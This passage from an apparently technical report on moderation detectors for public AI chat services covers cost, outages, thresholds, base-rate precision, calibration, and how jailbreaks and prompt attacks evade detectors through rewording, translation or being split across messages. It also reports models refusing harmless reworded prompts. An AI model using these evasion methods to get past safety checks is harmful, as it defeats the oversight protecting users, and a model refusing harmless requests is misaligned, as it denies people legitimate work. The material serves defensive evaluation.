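where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned in training, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each weight determines how much one activation counts towards or against a flag.

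A probe adds almost no computation or delay because it uses activations the main model has to compute anyway. However, the main model has to process the message before the probe can check it, so the service can stop the model before it writes anything but can't avoid that processing.

For many public services, access to the model's activations is the bigger obstacle. Companies that rent out models generally do not give customers the activations, so a probe is realistic only for an operator that runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Aila and GOV.UK Chat both rent their models. The operator must train a new probe whenever it changes the main model, because the same activation means something different in another model. Probes can also fail on kinds of prompts that were missing from their training data, even when they do well on familiar ones.

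### What operators can use in 2026

An operator doesn't have to build any of this from scratch. The oldest group of ready-made detectors consists of open-weight classifiers with a built-in list of harms, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. *DynaGuard* (2025), a paper on a model that accepts the user's own policies, includes the instructions for another of these classifiers, NemoGuard. Its list has 24 categories, including "Guns and Illegal Weapons", "Profanity" and "Unauthorized Advice". None covers off-topic requests, and the weapons category has no exception for history lessons.

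Policy-reading models let the operator supply the rules. OpenAI released two in October 2025 under the name gpt-oss-safeguard. They have 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and their licence allows free use (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, 2025). OpenAI does not serve these models, so operators have to run them on infrastructure they control. The smaller one fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, according to TechInformed.

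OpenAI recommends dividing the policy into instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not break the rules, and four to six short examples close to the boundary. Vague words such as "usually" can cause false alarms. The model can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 works best. That is enough for the rule on weapons with a few examples, but far too little for all 150 education rules that Kang and colleagues collected. The operator can ask for just a 0 or 1, or for the number of the broken rule and a short explanation. The rule number is useful to any service that counts strikes, because staff can use it to distinguish an attack from a request for a cover letter.

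These models take more time and money to run, but they are not necessarily more accurate. The larger one scored 46.3% on OpenAI's test with several policies, against 43.2% for GPT-5, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better on its particular task.

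OpenAI's own systems first run small classifiers, which forward only the messages that look relevant to a serious risk to the reasoning model. If the classifiers forward 5% of messages, the reasoning model processes 95% fewer. The classifiers have to be very sensitive, because the reasoning model never receives the messages they miss. GovTech suggests a similar arrangement, with an embedding-based check first and a cross-encoder to recheck uncertain cases.

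Cloud providers sell detectors along with the models they host. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets operators block topics on its Bedrock platform, which GOV.UK Chat also uses. According to AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, an operator can define up to 30 topics, each with a description of at most 200 characters and up to five sample phrases. This suits a bank that wants its chatbot to avoid investment advice. A lesson planner, though, would want to block everything except UK school lessons, and AWS warns against defining a topic by exception, such as "All contents except medical information". Even if the operator listed 30 separate topics instead, a request for a limerick for a sister's birthday would probably not match any of them.

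AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced a Standard tier that handles typing errors better and supports up to 60 languages. Operators who choose it must let AWS send the text to data centres in other regions for checking, which a public body may need to clear with its data protection staff. Operators can also set a denied topic to report matches without blocking them, to see how many legitimate messages it would catch before they turn blocking on.

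Microsoft lists twelve risks that its Foundry platform can detect in models or agents. They include hate, violence and attacks by users, but there is no general topic filter. For content such as violence, the operator chooses a severity level. Microsoft describes "High" as the most restrictive setting, but it flags only the most severe content and so blocks the least. An operator that wants the strictest filter could therefore choose the most lenient one by mistake.

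Ready-made classifiers can also fail in ways that are hard to explain. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer reports that Microsoft's filter blocked an instruction in French telling a chatbot to ask whether the user preferred the formal or informal word for "you". The filter returned only a category and severity, "Sexual (medium)", which gave no clue about what to change. If the filter had used a list of patterns, the developer could have found the rule responsible.

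For a narrow service, the best starting point is probably a trained classifier for off-topic prompts and a separate detector for attacks. A language model given the service's policy can handle the cases where their results are uncertain. An operator with few users may reasonably prefer to use a language model for everything, since running costs will be small and there will be little real data to train on.

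### When the detector is unavailable

Any detector can crash or respond too slowly, especially if it runs on another company's servers. A supplier that promises 99.9% availability can still be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the detector doesn't return a result in time, the service has to decide what to do with the unchecked message. It "fails closed" if it blocks the message and "fails open" if it lets it through.

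Suppliers have chosen different defaults. Lakera, Oak's supplier, makes a detector called Lakera Guard that can be connected through Apache APISIX, a program that passes requests between users and services. Apache APISIX's *ai-lakera-guard* describes a connection that waits up to five seconds for a verdict and, by default, blocks the message if none arrives. This applies even in the trial mode, which otherwise only logs what the detector flags, so an operator that believes it is only observing could block every user during an outage. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a similar choice for software agents, whose proposed changes do not go ahead if the check itself fails.

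Microsoft's filter, by contrast, failed open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, as it stood in 2024, a request would still complete if the filter was down or too slow, and the response would include an error indicating that the contents had not been filtered. Microsoft advises developers to check for this error, but a developer who doesn't know about it could run an unfiltered service without realising. The guardrails that CKEditor, a maker of text-editing software, offers for its AI assistant also fail open. Each failure is logged, and the log entry is the only record that the check did not run.

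Failing closed is safer, but a fault in the detector then takes down the whole service, which is a real problem for a teacher with a lesson in an hour. Failing open keeps the service running, but attacks go unblocked and unrecorded. The choice should depend on what other protection remains. Aila would still have its system prompt, its moderation agent and the teacher's review, and GOV.UK Chat would still check every answer, so a few minutes without an input check would be tolerable for either. A service with no output check has much less protection left and should block messages until the detector is working again.

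If the detector fails, the service can first retry it or switch to a simpler one that runs on its own servers. GovTech's classifiers are small enough for this, and a less accurate check is better than none. If the operator lets messages through unchecked, it can save them and check them once the detector works again, provided its privacy rules allow it.

The effect of a detector outage also depends on where the detector runs. GOV.UK Chat uses language models for both its jailbreak check and its answers, so if both depend on the same platform, an outage there would stop the answers too. A detector from a separate supplier can fail while the main model is working, so the choice between failing open (answering unchecked prompts) and failing closed (refusing them) matters more.

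The service should treat "no verdict" as a third result alongside pass and fail. The default refusal in the APISIX connection is "Request blocked by Lakera Guard", and a teacher who receives it during an outage would naturally assume they had done something wrong. They might retry the same harmless request several times. The service should tell them it is temporarily unavailable and should not count any of those attempts as a strike.

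## Choosing the threshold

Moving a detector's threshold only exchanges missed misuse for false alarms, or the reverse. Reducing both takes a better detector.

### A benchmark for a programming tutor

*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) measured this trade-off for a tutor that teaches programming. Students who attack such a tutor mostly want the full solution to an exercise instead of hints. The benchmark, from May 2026, has 369 attacks and 111 legitimate queries, all synthetic, in English and Brazilian Portuguese.

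Maiorano compared three defences. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails used GPT-4.1 to judge each query. Meta's Prompt Guard is a small classifier with 86 million parameters. Maiorano's own layered filter combines 30 regular expressions with checks on the structure of the query and the reply. It also detects repeated attempts, but this had no effect in a test of single messages.

| Defence | Bypass rate | False alarm rate | Average delay |
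|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | 0% | 16.22% | 1.5 seconds |
| Prompt Guard | 38.48% | 3.60% | 74 milliseconds |
| Layered filter | 46.34% | 0% | 2.5 milliseconds |

Maiorano favours the layered filter because a tutor that blocks honest questions discourages students from asking them. Some honest questions look like attacks, such as "Just tell me how to fix it, I've tried everything". NeMo flagged 6 of the 21 legitimate queries written in the voice of a curious beginner, but only 1 of the 22 written in the voice of someone testing the system's security. These numbers are too small to prove much, but if the pattern holds, NeMo would most often block the beginners a tutor is meant to help.

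The table shows each defence at one setting, and other settings change the ranking. When Maiorano raised Prompt Guard's threshold from 0.01 to 0.99, its bypass rate rose from 36% to 65%. At 0.05, its bypass rate was 40.7% and it raised no false alarms. That is a lower bypass rate than the layered filter's with the same number of false alarms, although Maiorano writes that no threshold achieved this. NeMo's "permissive" setting did better still, with a bypass rate of 2.4% and no false alarms. The layered filter's advantages are therefore speed and price. NeMo took about 1.7 seconds per query at the permissive setting, and Maiorano puts the cost of NeMo's standard setting at $12.50 per 1,000 queries.

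A threshold chosen after seeing the test results tends to look better than it is. Maiorano avoided this by choosing Prompt Guard's main threshold on a separate set of queries, aiming for a false alarm rate of at most 1%. The rate on the main test was 3.6%. The separate set probably had only about 28 legitimate queries, too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 3%, since a single false alarm would have made the rate 3.6%.

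The layered filter's average also hides a large difference between languages. The filter missed 25% of the English attacks and 73% of the Portuguese ones, largely because its patterns covered English better.

### Why most flags are wrong when attacks are rare

Attacks made up 77% of the queries in the tutoring benchmark. NeMo flagged 387 queries, of which 369 were attacks, so its precision was 95%. Attacks are a far smaller share of the queries a real service receives, so precision would be lower there even if the detector caught the same share of attacks and wrongly flagged the same share of legitimate queries.

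GOV.UK Chat provides one of the few public figures for the base rate of jailbreak attempts. The Government Digital Service counted 508 attempts among 26,508 questions (23,838 in its web pilot and 2,670 in its app pilot), or 1.9%, though this can include only recognised attempts. For a similar service, 2% is a reasonable working base rate.

If π is the base rate, b the bypass rate and f the false alarm rate, then

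precision = π(1 − b) / [π(1 − b) + (1 − π)f]

The numerator is the share of all messages that are attacks the detector catches. The denominator is that share plus the share that are legitimate messages it flags. The results below assume a base rate of 2%, so 10,000 messages contain 200 attacks and 9,800 legitimate messages.

| Defence | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
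| NeMo Guardrails | 200 | About 1,590 | 11% |
| Prompt Guard | About 123 | About 353 | 26% |
| Layered filter | About 107 | None observed | Unknown |

Eight of every nine messages that NeMo flags would be legitimate. Legitimate messages outnumber attacks 49 to 1, so even a modest false alarm rate produces more false alarms than there are attacks.

The layered filter raised no false alarms on 111 queries, but its precision is unknown because that is too few queries to establish that it never raises them. If its true false-alarm rate were f, the chance of seeing none in 111 independent queries would be (1 − f)^111. This is 5% when f is about 2.7%, which Maiorano reports as the upper limit. At that rate, the filter would raise about 260 false alarms in 10,000 messages, and its precision would be 29%, hardly better than Prompt Guard's. Prompt Guard and NeMo also raised no false alarms at their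 other settings, and the same upper limit applies to them.

As a rule of thumb, if a detector raises no false alarms in n legitimate messages, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3/n. An operator who wants to show that the rate is below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 legitimate messages without a false alarm. These are easy to collect once a service is running, since nearly every message is legitimate, but somebody has to check the ones the detector flags.

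Detectors that score very well in tests have the same problem. The classifier that Shire and Kim (2026) trained in *PIDS-Bench* reached an F1 score of 0.988 on a conventional test, but its precision would be 89% if one message in ten were an attack, 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand. By the same formula, it would be about 60% at GOV.UK Chat's rate. Because operators rarely know their base rate exactly, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision across a plausible range of rates.

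Precision also depends on which legitimate messages a service receives. Shire and Kim's classifier flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts in the conventional test, but 31% of harmless prompts that touched on subjects such as security or system prompts, taken from public collections. Suppose that 5% of a lesson planner's legitimate messages came from computing teachers preparing lessons on cyber security, and that the classifier flagged 31% of those too. Its overall false alarm rate would more than double, from 1.2% to 2.7%, and these teachers' messages would account for over half of the false alarms.

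In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found a similar effect in records of AI agents' actions, rather than typed prompts. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attack would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless record 88% of the time. At a base rate of 2%, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every real attack it flagged. Changing only the mix of harmless records moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so a high figure quoted by a supplier is little guide to how many flags will be right.

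The formula also gives the false alarm rate an operator needs. At a base rate of 2%, a detector that catches all misuse can flag at most about 2% of legitimate messages if half of its flags are to be right, and at most 0.23% if nine in ten are to be right. None of the false alarm rates in the tutoring benchmark demonstrably meets the 0.23% limit.

### What a score means

To set a threshold sensibly, an operator needs to know how often messages with a given score are misuse. A detector is calibrated if its scores match those frequencies, so that about nine in ten messages scoring 0.9 are misuse. The usual way to measure calibration is to group messages by score, find the gap between each group's average score and the share of its messages that are misuse, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. The result is called the expected calibration error, and it is 0 when calibration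 is perfect.

Language models used as detectors tend to be overconfident, meaning their scores are closer to 0 or 1 than their accuracy justifies. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found this in all six general-purpose models it tested on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. A common remedy is temperature scaling, in which the operator converts each score p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), divides by a constant T and converts the result back. With T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. In Hu's tests, fitting a separate T for each model reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

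Scaling makes the scores easier to interpret but does not make the detector better at telling misuse from legitimate messages. It preserves the order of the scores, and any score above 0.5 stays above 0.5. When Shire and Kim applied it to their classifier, the calibration error halved, but the false alarm rate on their full set of difficult harmless prompts stayed at 38%. In one training run, about a third of those prompts scored 0.9 or higher, so a slightly higher threshold would not have cleared them.

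Calibration also holds only for the mix of messages used to measure it, and half of the messages used for GovTech's classifier were off-topic. To convert a score from half-and-half data to a service with base rate π, the operator multiplies the odds by π / (1 − π). A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 2%, these fall to about 0.18 to 1, a probability of 16%. A score of 0.5 becomes a probability of 2%, and a 90% probability of misuse requires a score of 0.998. The conversion optimistically assumes that the service's legitimate messages and misuse resemble those in the test data, but it is still much more accurate than using the unconverted score.

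A threshold of 0.5 is conventional but not neutral. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests detectors on South-East Asian languages and cultures, found that two of them, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, had their best F1 scores at thresholds around 0.1. When Shire and Kim trained the same classifier five times from different random starting points, the threshold with the best F1 on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.90, although the five versions performed almost equally well. An operator should therefore reset the threshold after any retraining, even if nothing else has changed.

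Some detectors produce scores so close to 0 or 1 that there is almost no room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a detector that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. When the researchers limited it to a false alarm rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. A version that gave its verdict without reasoning had well-spread scores and a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

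### Confidently wrong

Operators often set a threshold on one collection of prompts and then keep it while attackers try new attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, June 2026) tested how such changes affect the scores of three detectors that anyone can download, one from the security company ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one public dataset, then applied it unchanged to other kinds of attack.

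The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks. They did well on typed jailbreaks, missing between 1% and 14%. They did worst on instructions hidden in documents, a separate threat from misuse by users. They also missed between 53% and 84% of the attacks in the dataset used to set the thresholds, so a strict limit on false alarms meant missing many attacks even before the attacks changed.

The scores on missed attacks hardly varied. Wherever there were enough misses to measure, the detectors rated them on average at least 99% likely to be safe. This is partly because the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack scores below the threshold by definition, so every miss had to be rated at least 97% likely to be safe. Biswas checked for this effect and found that the average score on misses was between about 0.001 and 0.007, well below the thresholds in most cases, so the detectors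 were scoring missed attacks like ordinary messages rather than borderline ones.

The usual calibration error, calculated across all inputs, can hide this. For the larger Prompt Guard model, tested on harmful instructions hidden in documents, the error was only 0.062 across all inputs but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Harmless inputs outnumbered attacks by 13 to 1, so the detector's correct low scores on them outweighed its mistakes on the attacks. On a service with a base rate of 2%, a useless detector that gave every message a score of 0 would have a calibration error of only 0.02. An operator should therefore also calculate the error on known attacks alone.

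The false alarm rate also varied between datasets. With thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the two Prompt Guard models flagged 17% and 20% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak dataset. The three detectors flagged between 13% and 46% of harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attacks.

These results suggest that sending uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model, a popular safeguard, is not enough. It does reduce ordinary errors. In Hu's tests, handing over the half of the items on which Google's Gemma 2 was least confident cut the error rate on the rest from 17% to 8%. But it would miss an attack that scores 0.001, because the detector would not be uncertain about it. To find such attacks, staff also need to read a random sample of the messages that the detector passed. If the layered filter missed 93 attacks in 10,000 messages, a sample of 500 unflagged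 messages would contain about five.

### A log entry, a block or a strike

The best threshold depends on what a flag triggers. Suppose that a false alarm does harm C_FA, a miss does harm C_M, and a message has probability p of being misuse. Flagging it risks an expected harm of (1 − p)C_FA, and letting it pass risks pC_M. Flagging is better when p is above

t* = C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses this rule instead of a fixed threshold of 0.5 to sort alerts for security teams. A public AI service can use one detector with a different threshold for each action. The harms in the table are illustrative, and the last column converts each probability into a score calibrated on half-and-half data, assuming a base rate of 2%.

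| A flag triggers | Harm of a false alarm compared with a miss | Act if the probability of misuse exceeds | Equivalent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log entry | 1 to 19 | 5% | 0.72 |
| A block | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.98 |
| A strike | 19 to 1 | 95% | 0.999 |

A mistaken log entry only wastes a little staff time and takes away some of the user's privacy, so the threshold for logging can be low. Even so, at 30 seconds per flag, staff would need about 15 hours to review the 1,790 flags NeMo raised per 10,000 messages. A mistaken block interrupts someone who did nothing wrong, though they can usually rephrase the question. A mistaken strike stays on the user's record and, with later mistakes, can lead to a wrongful ban. Failing to record a deserved strike does much less harm, because a persistent attacker will soon provide more evidence.

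The harm of a miss depends on what happens after the input check. Maiorano sent the 171 attacks that the layered filter had missed to a tutor running on GPT-4.1. The model provider's own filter stopped 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. A pattern-based check found no leaked solutions, though it may have overlooked subtle ones. Blocking these messages earlier would therefore have gained little. A service with similar protection after the input check can set a high threshold for blocking, but one whose model has no other protection needs a lower threshold.

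The same reasoning can help an operator choose between detectors. Hu adds up false alarms and misses, weighting each miss by how much worse it is than a false alarm, and finds that the best model changes with both the weight and the base rate. By this measure, with λ as the weight, the total harm over 10,000 messages on the programming tutor is 1,590 for NeMo, 353 + 77λ for Prompt Guard and 93λ for the layered filter. The layered filter does the least harm if a miss is less than about 17 times as bad as a false alarm, and NeMo does the least above that ratio. Prompt Guard is never the best choice at its main setting. If a miss is less than eight times as bad as a false alarm, NeMo does more harm than having no detector at all.

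This ranking depends heavily on the layered filter's measured false alarm rate of zero. If its true rate were 2.7%, Prompt Guard would be the best of the three whenever a miss was between about 6 and 16 times as bad as a false alarm. The permissive version of NeMo would beat all three if its own false alarm rate were truly zero, but it is slower and incurs a fee for every message.

For strikes, requiring a second detector to agree is more practical than relying on a very high threshold alone. Few operators have the labelled messages needed to tell whether a message scoring 0.999 is more likely to be an attack than one scoring 0.99, and some harmless prompts about security get extremely high scores. Suppose Prompt Guard checked all 10,000 messages and NeMo rechecked only the 476 that Prompt Guard flagged. If their mistakes were independent, both would flag the same 123 attacks but only about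 57 legitimate messages, raising precision from 26% to 68%. NeMo would delay fewer than one message in twenty, and its fee would fall from $125 to about $6.

The recheck works because attacks are far more common among flagged messages (26%) than among all messages (2%). The real gain would probably be smaller, since both detectors may wrongly flag a frustrated student's plea for the answer. Even at 68% precision, nearly a third of the strikes would go to people who had done nothing wrong, so a member of staff should read the message before a strike counts.

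## How rewording changes a detector's verdict

A threshold turns a score into a verdict, but the score depends on the user's exact words. If a lesson planner's detector flags a teacher's request, the teacher may get through by rephrasing the request for the same lesson. Someone misusing the service can do this too. The label flip rate measures this instability as the share of texts for which at least one rewording with the same meaning reverses the detector's verdict.

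### How detectors come to rely on particular words

A classifier learns differences between the two kinds of example in its training data, and the easiest difference to learn is often a word. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes how this happens when developers train models to resist prompt attacks. Certain phrases are common in the attacks but rare in harmless messages, so a model can reduce its training errors by reacting to those phrases without understanding what the message asks for. It then misses attacks worded differently and rejects harmless messages that contain the phrases.

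A classifier can also use a whole subject as a shortcut. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) explains that if the training data labels every prompt that mentions a firearm as unsafe, a classifier can catch most harmful requests but also flag legitimate questions from teachers, journalists and lawyers. *GLiGuard* (2026) traces some of a classifier's mistakes to words such as "charge" and "punish" used innocently.

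The same habit probably explains a gap in the results of *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 detectors that includes harmless requests written like jailbreak attempts. The median false alarm rate on these requests was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose language models used as detectors.

Detectors that check a model's replies also rely on shortcuts. WildGuardMix, a public training set, contains 21,286 replies to harmful prompts. Half of them (10,651) are refusals, and every refusal is labelled "unharmful". A detector trained on this data can learn to treat the language of refusal as proof that a reply is harmless, whatever else the reply contains. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that this cue made seven detectors miss an average of 16.39% of harmful replies. They reduced the average to 3.44% by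 suppressing a small number of components inside each detector. Two other detectors, trained on a wider variety of safe replies, missed only about 5% without this change.

### Flip rates for six open detectors

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), from Qualcomm AI Research, measured flip rates for two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language, and then paraphrased those responses. It discarded any paraphrase that it judged to have changed the meaning.

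Each detector gave every text a safety score between 0 and 1. A high score means safe, the reverse of a misuse score. A text that scores below 0.5 is flagged. Pinneri and Louizos grouped the original texts by score and calculated a flip rate for each group.

| Detector | Confidently unsafe (0.25 or below) | Confidently safe (0.75 or above) | Ambiguous (in between) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.00% | 0.25% | 83.33% |
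| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.00% | 0.80% | 76.92% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.00% | 0.06% | 23.55% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.71% | 0.77% | 48.58% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.90% | 0.58% | 50.00% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.12% | 0.49% | 51.35% |

Changed verdicts are unsurprising in the ambiguous group, where a small change in score can cross the threshold. They are more worrying in the confidently unsafe group. For half of the texts that Llama Guard 3 8B confidently flagged, it rated at least one paraphrase safe. It reversed its verdict on only one in 400 confidently safe texts.

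The 50% flip rate exaggerates the effect of rewording a message once. Pinneri and Louizos counted a flip if any paraphrase of a text reversed the verdict, so the rate grows with the number of paraphrases. If each text had ten independent paraphrases, a 7% chance of reversal per paraphrase would be enough to produce a 50% flip rate. The rate is more relevant to a determined user who keeps trying. The paraphrases were also of the model's responses rather than users' prompts, so the results apply more directly to output moderation.

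The unsafe groups also seem to have been small. Pinneri and Louizos do not give their sizes, but for every detector, the flip rate they report for all texts that scored below 0.5 matches a fraction with a denominator under 60. Llama Guard 3 8B's rate of 59.09%, for example, matches 13 flips in 22 texts. If that is the right fraction, fewer than 22 texts were confidently unsafe. With 20 texts, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The safe groups must have been far larger, since a rate of 0.06% requires at least about 1,500 texts.

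This imbalance may explain part of the difference between the groups. When nearly all the texts are harmless, some of the few that score as unsafe will do so only because of their wording, and most rephrasings of them would score as safe.

Some of the flips may also be correct. Pinneri and Louizos checked their paraphrase judge against sentence pairs people had rated for similarity. At its ordinary setting, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had been rated very similar by people. One of their examples rewords "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access", which raised Llama Guard's safety score from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence allows authorised people in, so a detector could reasonably score it differently.

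### Rewording what the user types

When other researchers have reworded users' requests in English, most detectors have changed their verdicts much less. Waibl and colleagues reworded 380 synthetic harmful prompts because they suspected that the style of the model that wrote them made them easier to detect. One detector, from the same model family as the writer, had its detection rate across all 1,100 harmful prompts fall from about 97% to 94%, a net loss of about 33 prompts, or 9% of those reworded. No other detector's rate changed much, although an overall rate can stay steady when individual verdicts change in both directions.

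Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, counted individual changes in verdict. They tested 19 guards, which are detectors that check each action an AI agent proposes, such as sending an email, against the user's request. They kept the 1,220 proposed actions the same and changed only the wording of the 58 user requests that led to them. The six English rewordings included typing errors, several styles written by a language model and a paraphrase by a person.

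Demirkiran and Ernstberger also ran a placebo in which only the spacing changed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reversed 12.7% of its verdicts on the placebo, so without this control it would have looked highly sensitive to wording. After they subtracted each guard's placebo rate, English rewording added at most 1.4 percentage points to the flip rate of any general-purpose guard. The largest increase was 3.5 points, for ShieldAgent, which was built specifically to judge agents.

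These low rates may not carry over to a chatbot's input check. The strongest guard, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave identical verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the user's request, so its verdicts apparently depended on the actions and the record of what the agent had done. An input detector usually receives only the user's words.

Testing a harmful request in several wordings can reveal failures that testing a single wording misses. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested five language models' own refusals, not separate detectors. They sent each model 370 harmful requests in five wordings, including the original, a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. No single rewording was the most dangerous for every model, and most of the statistically significant effects made the models safer. But different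 requests failed in different wordings. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe reply in their original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other. When the researchers sent two of the models the original wording five times, no new failures appeared.

For between 6% and 18% of a separate set of 250 harmless prompts, the models also answered the original but refused at least one new wording. A test that rewords only attacks would miss these refusals. Testing every request in one wording revealed, on average, 53% of the unsafe replies found with all five wordings, while testing three revealed 85%. An operator testing its own detector could therefore start with a placebo and about three wordings of each prompt, including harmless ones.

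If the detector is a language model, rewording its own instructions can also change its verdicts. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reworded the instructions given to a model that judges whether replies are harmful, while keeping their structure the same. The share of replies it labeled harmful varied by 10.8 points on average. An operator should therefore keep the detector's instructions constant when measuring how it responds to reworded prompts.

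### Translation

Translation is a harder test because it replaces nearly every word. *MrGuard* (2025) uses a consistency score, the share of texts on which a detector gives the same verdict in two languages. With a single translation per text, the score equals 100% minus the label flip rate.

High consistency is not enough, since a detector that never flags anything is perfectly consistent. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also measured accuracy. The study, partly from GovTech, covers 1,341 texts in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, and their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. About three-quarters of the texts are unsafe. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for five of the 13 detectors tested.

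| Detector | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.50 | 0.59 | 18.49 | 0.57 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.89 | 68.82 | 39.04 | 2.32 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.76 | 53.05 | 52.81 | 46.84 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.04 | 82.47 | 84.28 | 83.26 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.73 | 86.64 | 81.57 | 76.67 |

An F1 score of 0.57 out of 100 means AWS's detector caught only about 0.3% of the unsafe Tamil texts. It ran with default settings, so this result may not apply to the newer Standard tier, which supports many more languages. WildGuard was among the best detectors on Singlish but nearly useless on Tamil, so an operator could not have predicted this failure from its English results. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard show that the failure is avoidable.

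In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's experiment, translating the request also caused more flips than rewording it in English. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation into French raised the flip rate by an average of 1.5 points, and translation into Amharic, for which much less training text exists, raised it by 4.4. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili. Two much larger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, barely changed.

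The kind of mistake tended to depend on the guard's size. Every significant increase in missed attacks came from a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest was 7.4 points. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly blocked more harmless actions, by up to 5 points. The effect on a single request can be much larger than these averages. One guard blocked 12% of the agent's actions when a request for a highly rated hotel in Paris was in English, and 92% when it was in Turkish. A service that counted those blocks as strikes would restrict users because of the language they wrote in.

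Results for language models' own refusals are more mixed. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compared 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. Severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme results. A fluent speaker should therefore check translated test prompts, because a safe answer to a garbled request does not show that the model would answer the real request safely.

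A detector may not need training in every language, which would be expensive. *CREST* (2025) sorts 100 languages into groups of similar ones, translates the training data into 13 of them and relies on the detector to apply what it learns to the rest. An operator that supports only a few languages can translate its test set into them to check whether it needs a different detector. The programming tutor's layered filter would have failed this test, because it missed far more attacks in Portuguese than in English.

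### Requests spread over several messages

A user can also spread a request over a conversation, so that no single message states it. According to *Conf-Guard* (2026), most classifiers judge one turn at a time and cannot use the earlier ones. Such a classifier may give a defensible verdict on every message and still miss what the user is asking for.

*AgentHazard* (2026) tested four detectors on harmful tasks for computer-using agents, with each task divided into steps. Given only the first step, no detector flagged more than 5% of the tasks. Given all the steps joined together, Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 27.03%, up from 4.11%, and the three sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged between 15% and 17%. Even the best detector still missed nearly three-quarters of the tasks. Qwen3Guard's size made little difference, which suggests that the problem lies in the detectors' training data rather than their size.

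Qwen3Guard did worse than Llama Guard on the previous test but much better on ordinary dialogue, though the two tests used Llama Guard models of different sizes. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested detectors on conversations written by people. Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.997, meaning it almost always scored a harmful conversation above a harmless one, while the small version of Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of only 0.695. A third detector, trained only on synthetic conversations to track risk as it builds up, reached 0.919.

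Joining the messages is therefore worthwhile, but the detector also needs training on conversations like those it will check. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), which examines image stories built over several requests, recommends keeping the user's inputs in order and judging their combined meaning before generating each new image. A chatbot can do the same before each reply, as OpenAI's jailbreak check does when it includes earlier turns.

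Checking a conversation repeatedly also gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages and its mistakes are independent, 18% of legitimate 20-message conversations will contain at least one false alarm. If it rereads the whole conversation each time, one innocent phrase near the start could trigger several flags. *Conf-Guard* measures false alarms as the share of harmless conversations that the detector halts, which is closer to what users experience than a rate per message. An operator that counts strikes should probably count at most one per conversation, so that one misunderstanding doesn't add several.

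### Training a detector to be consistent

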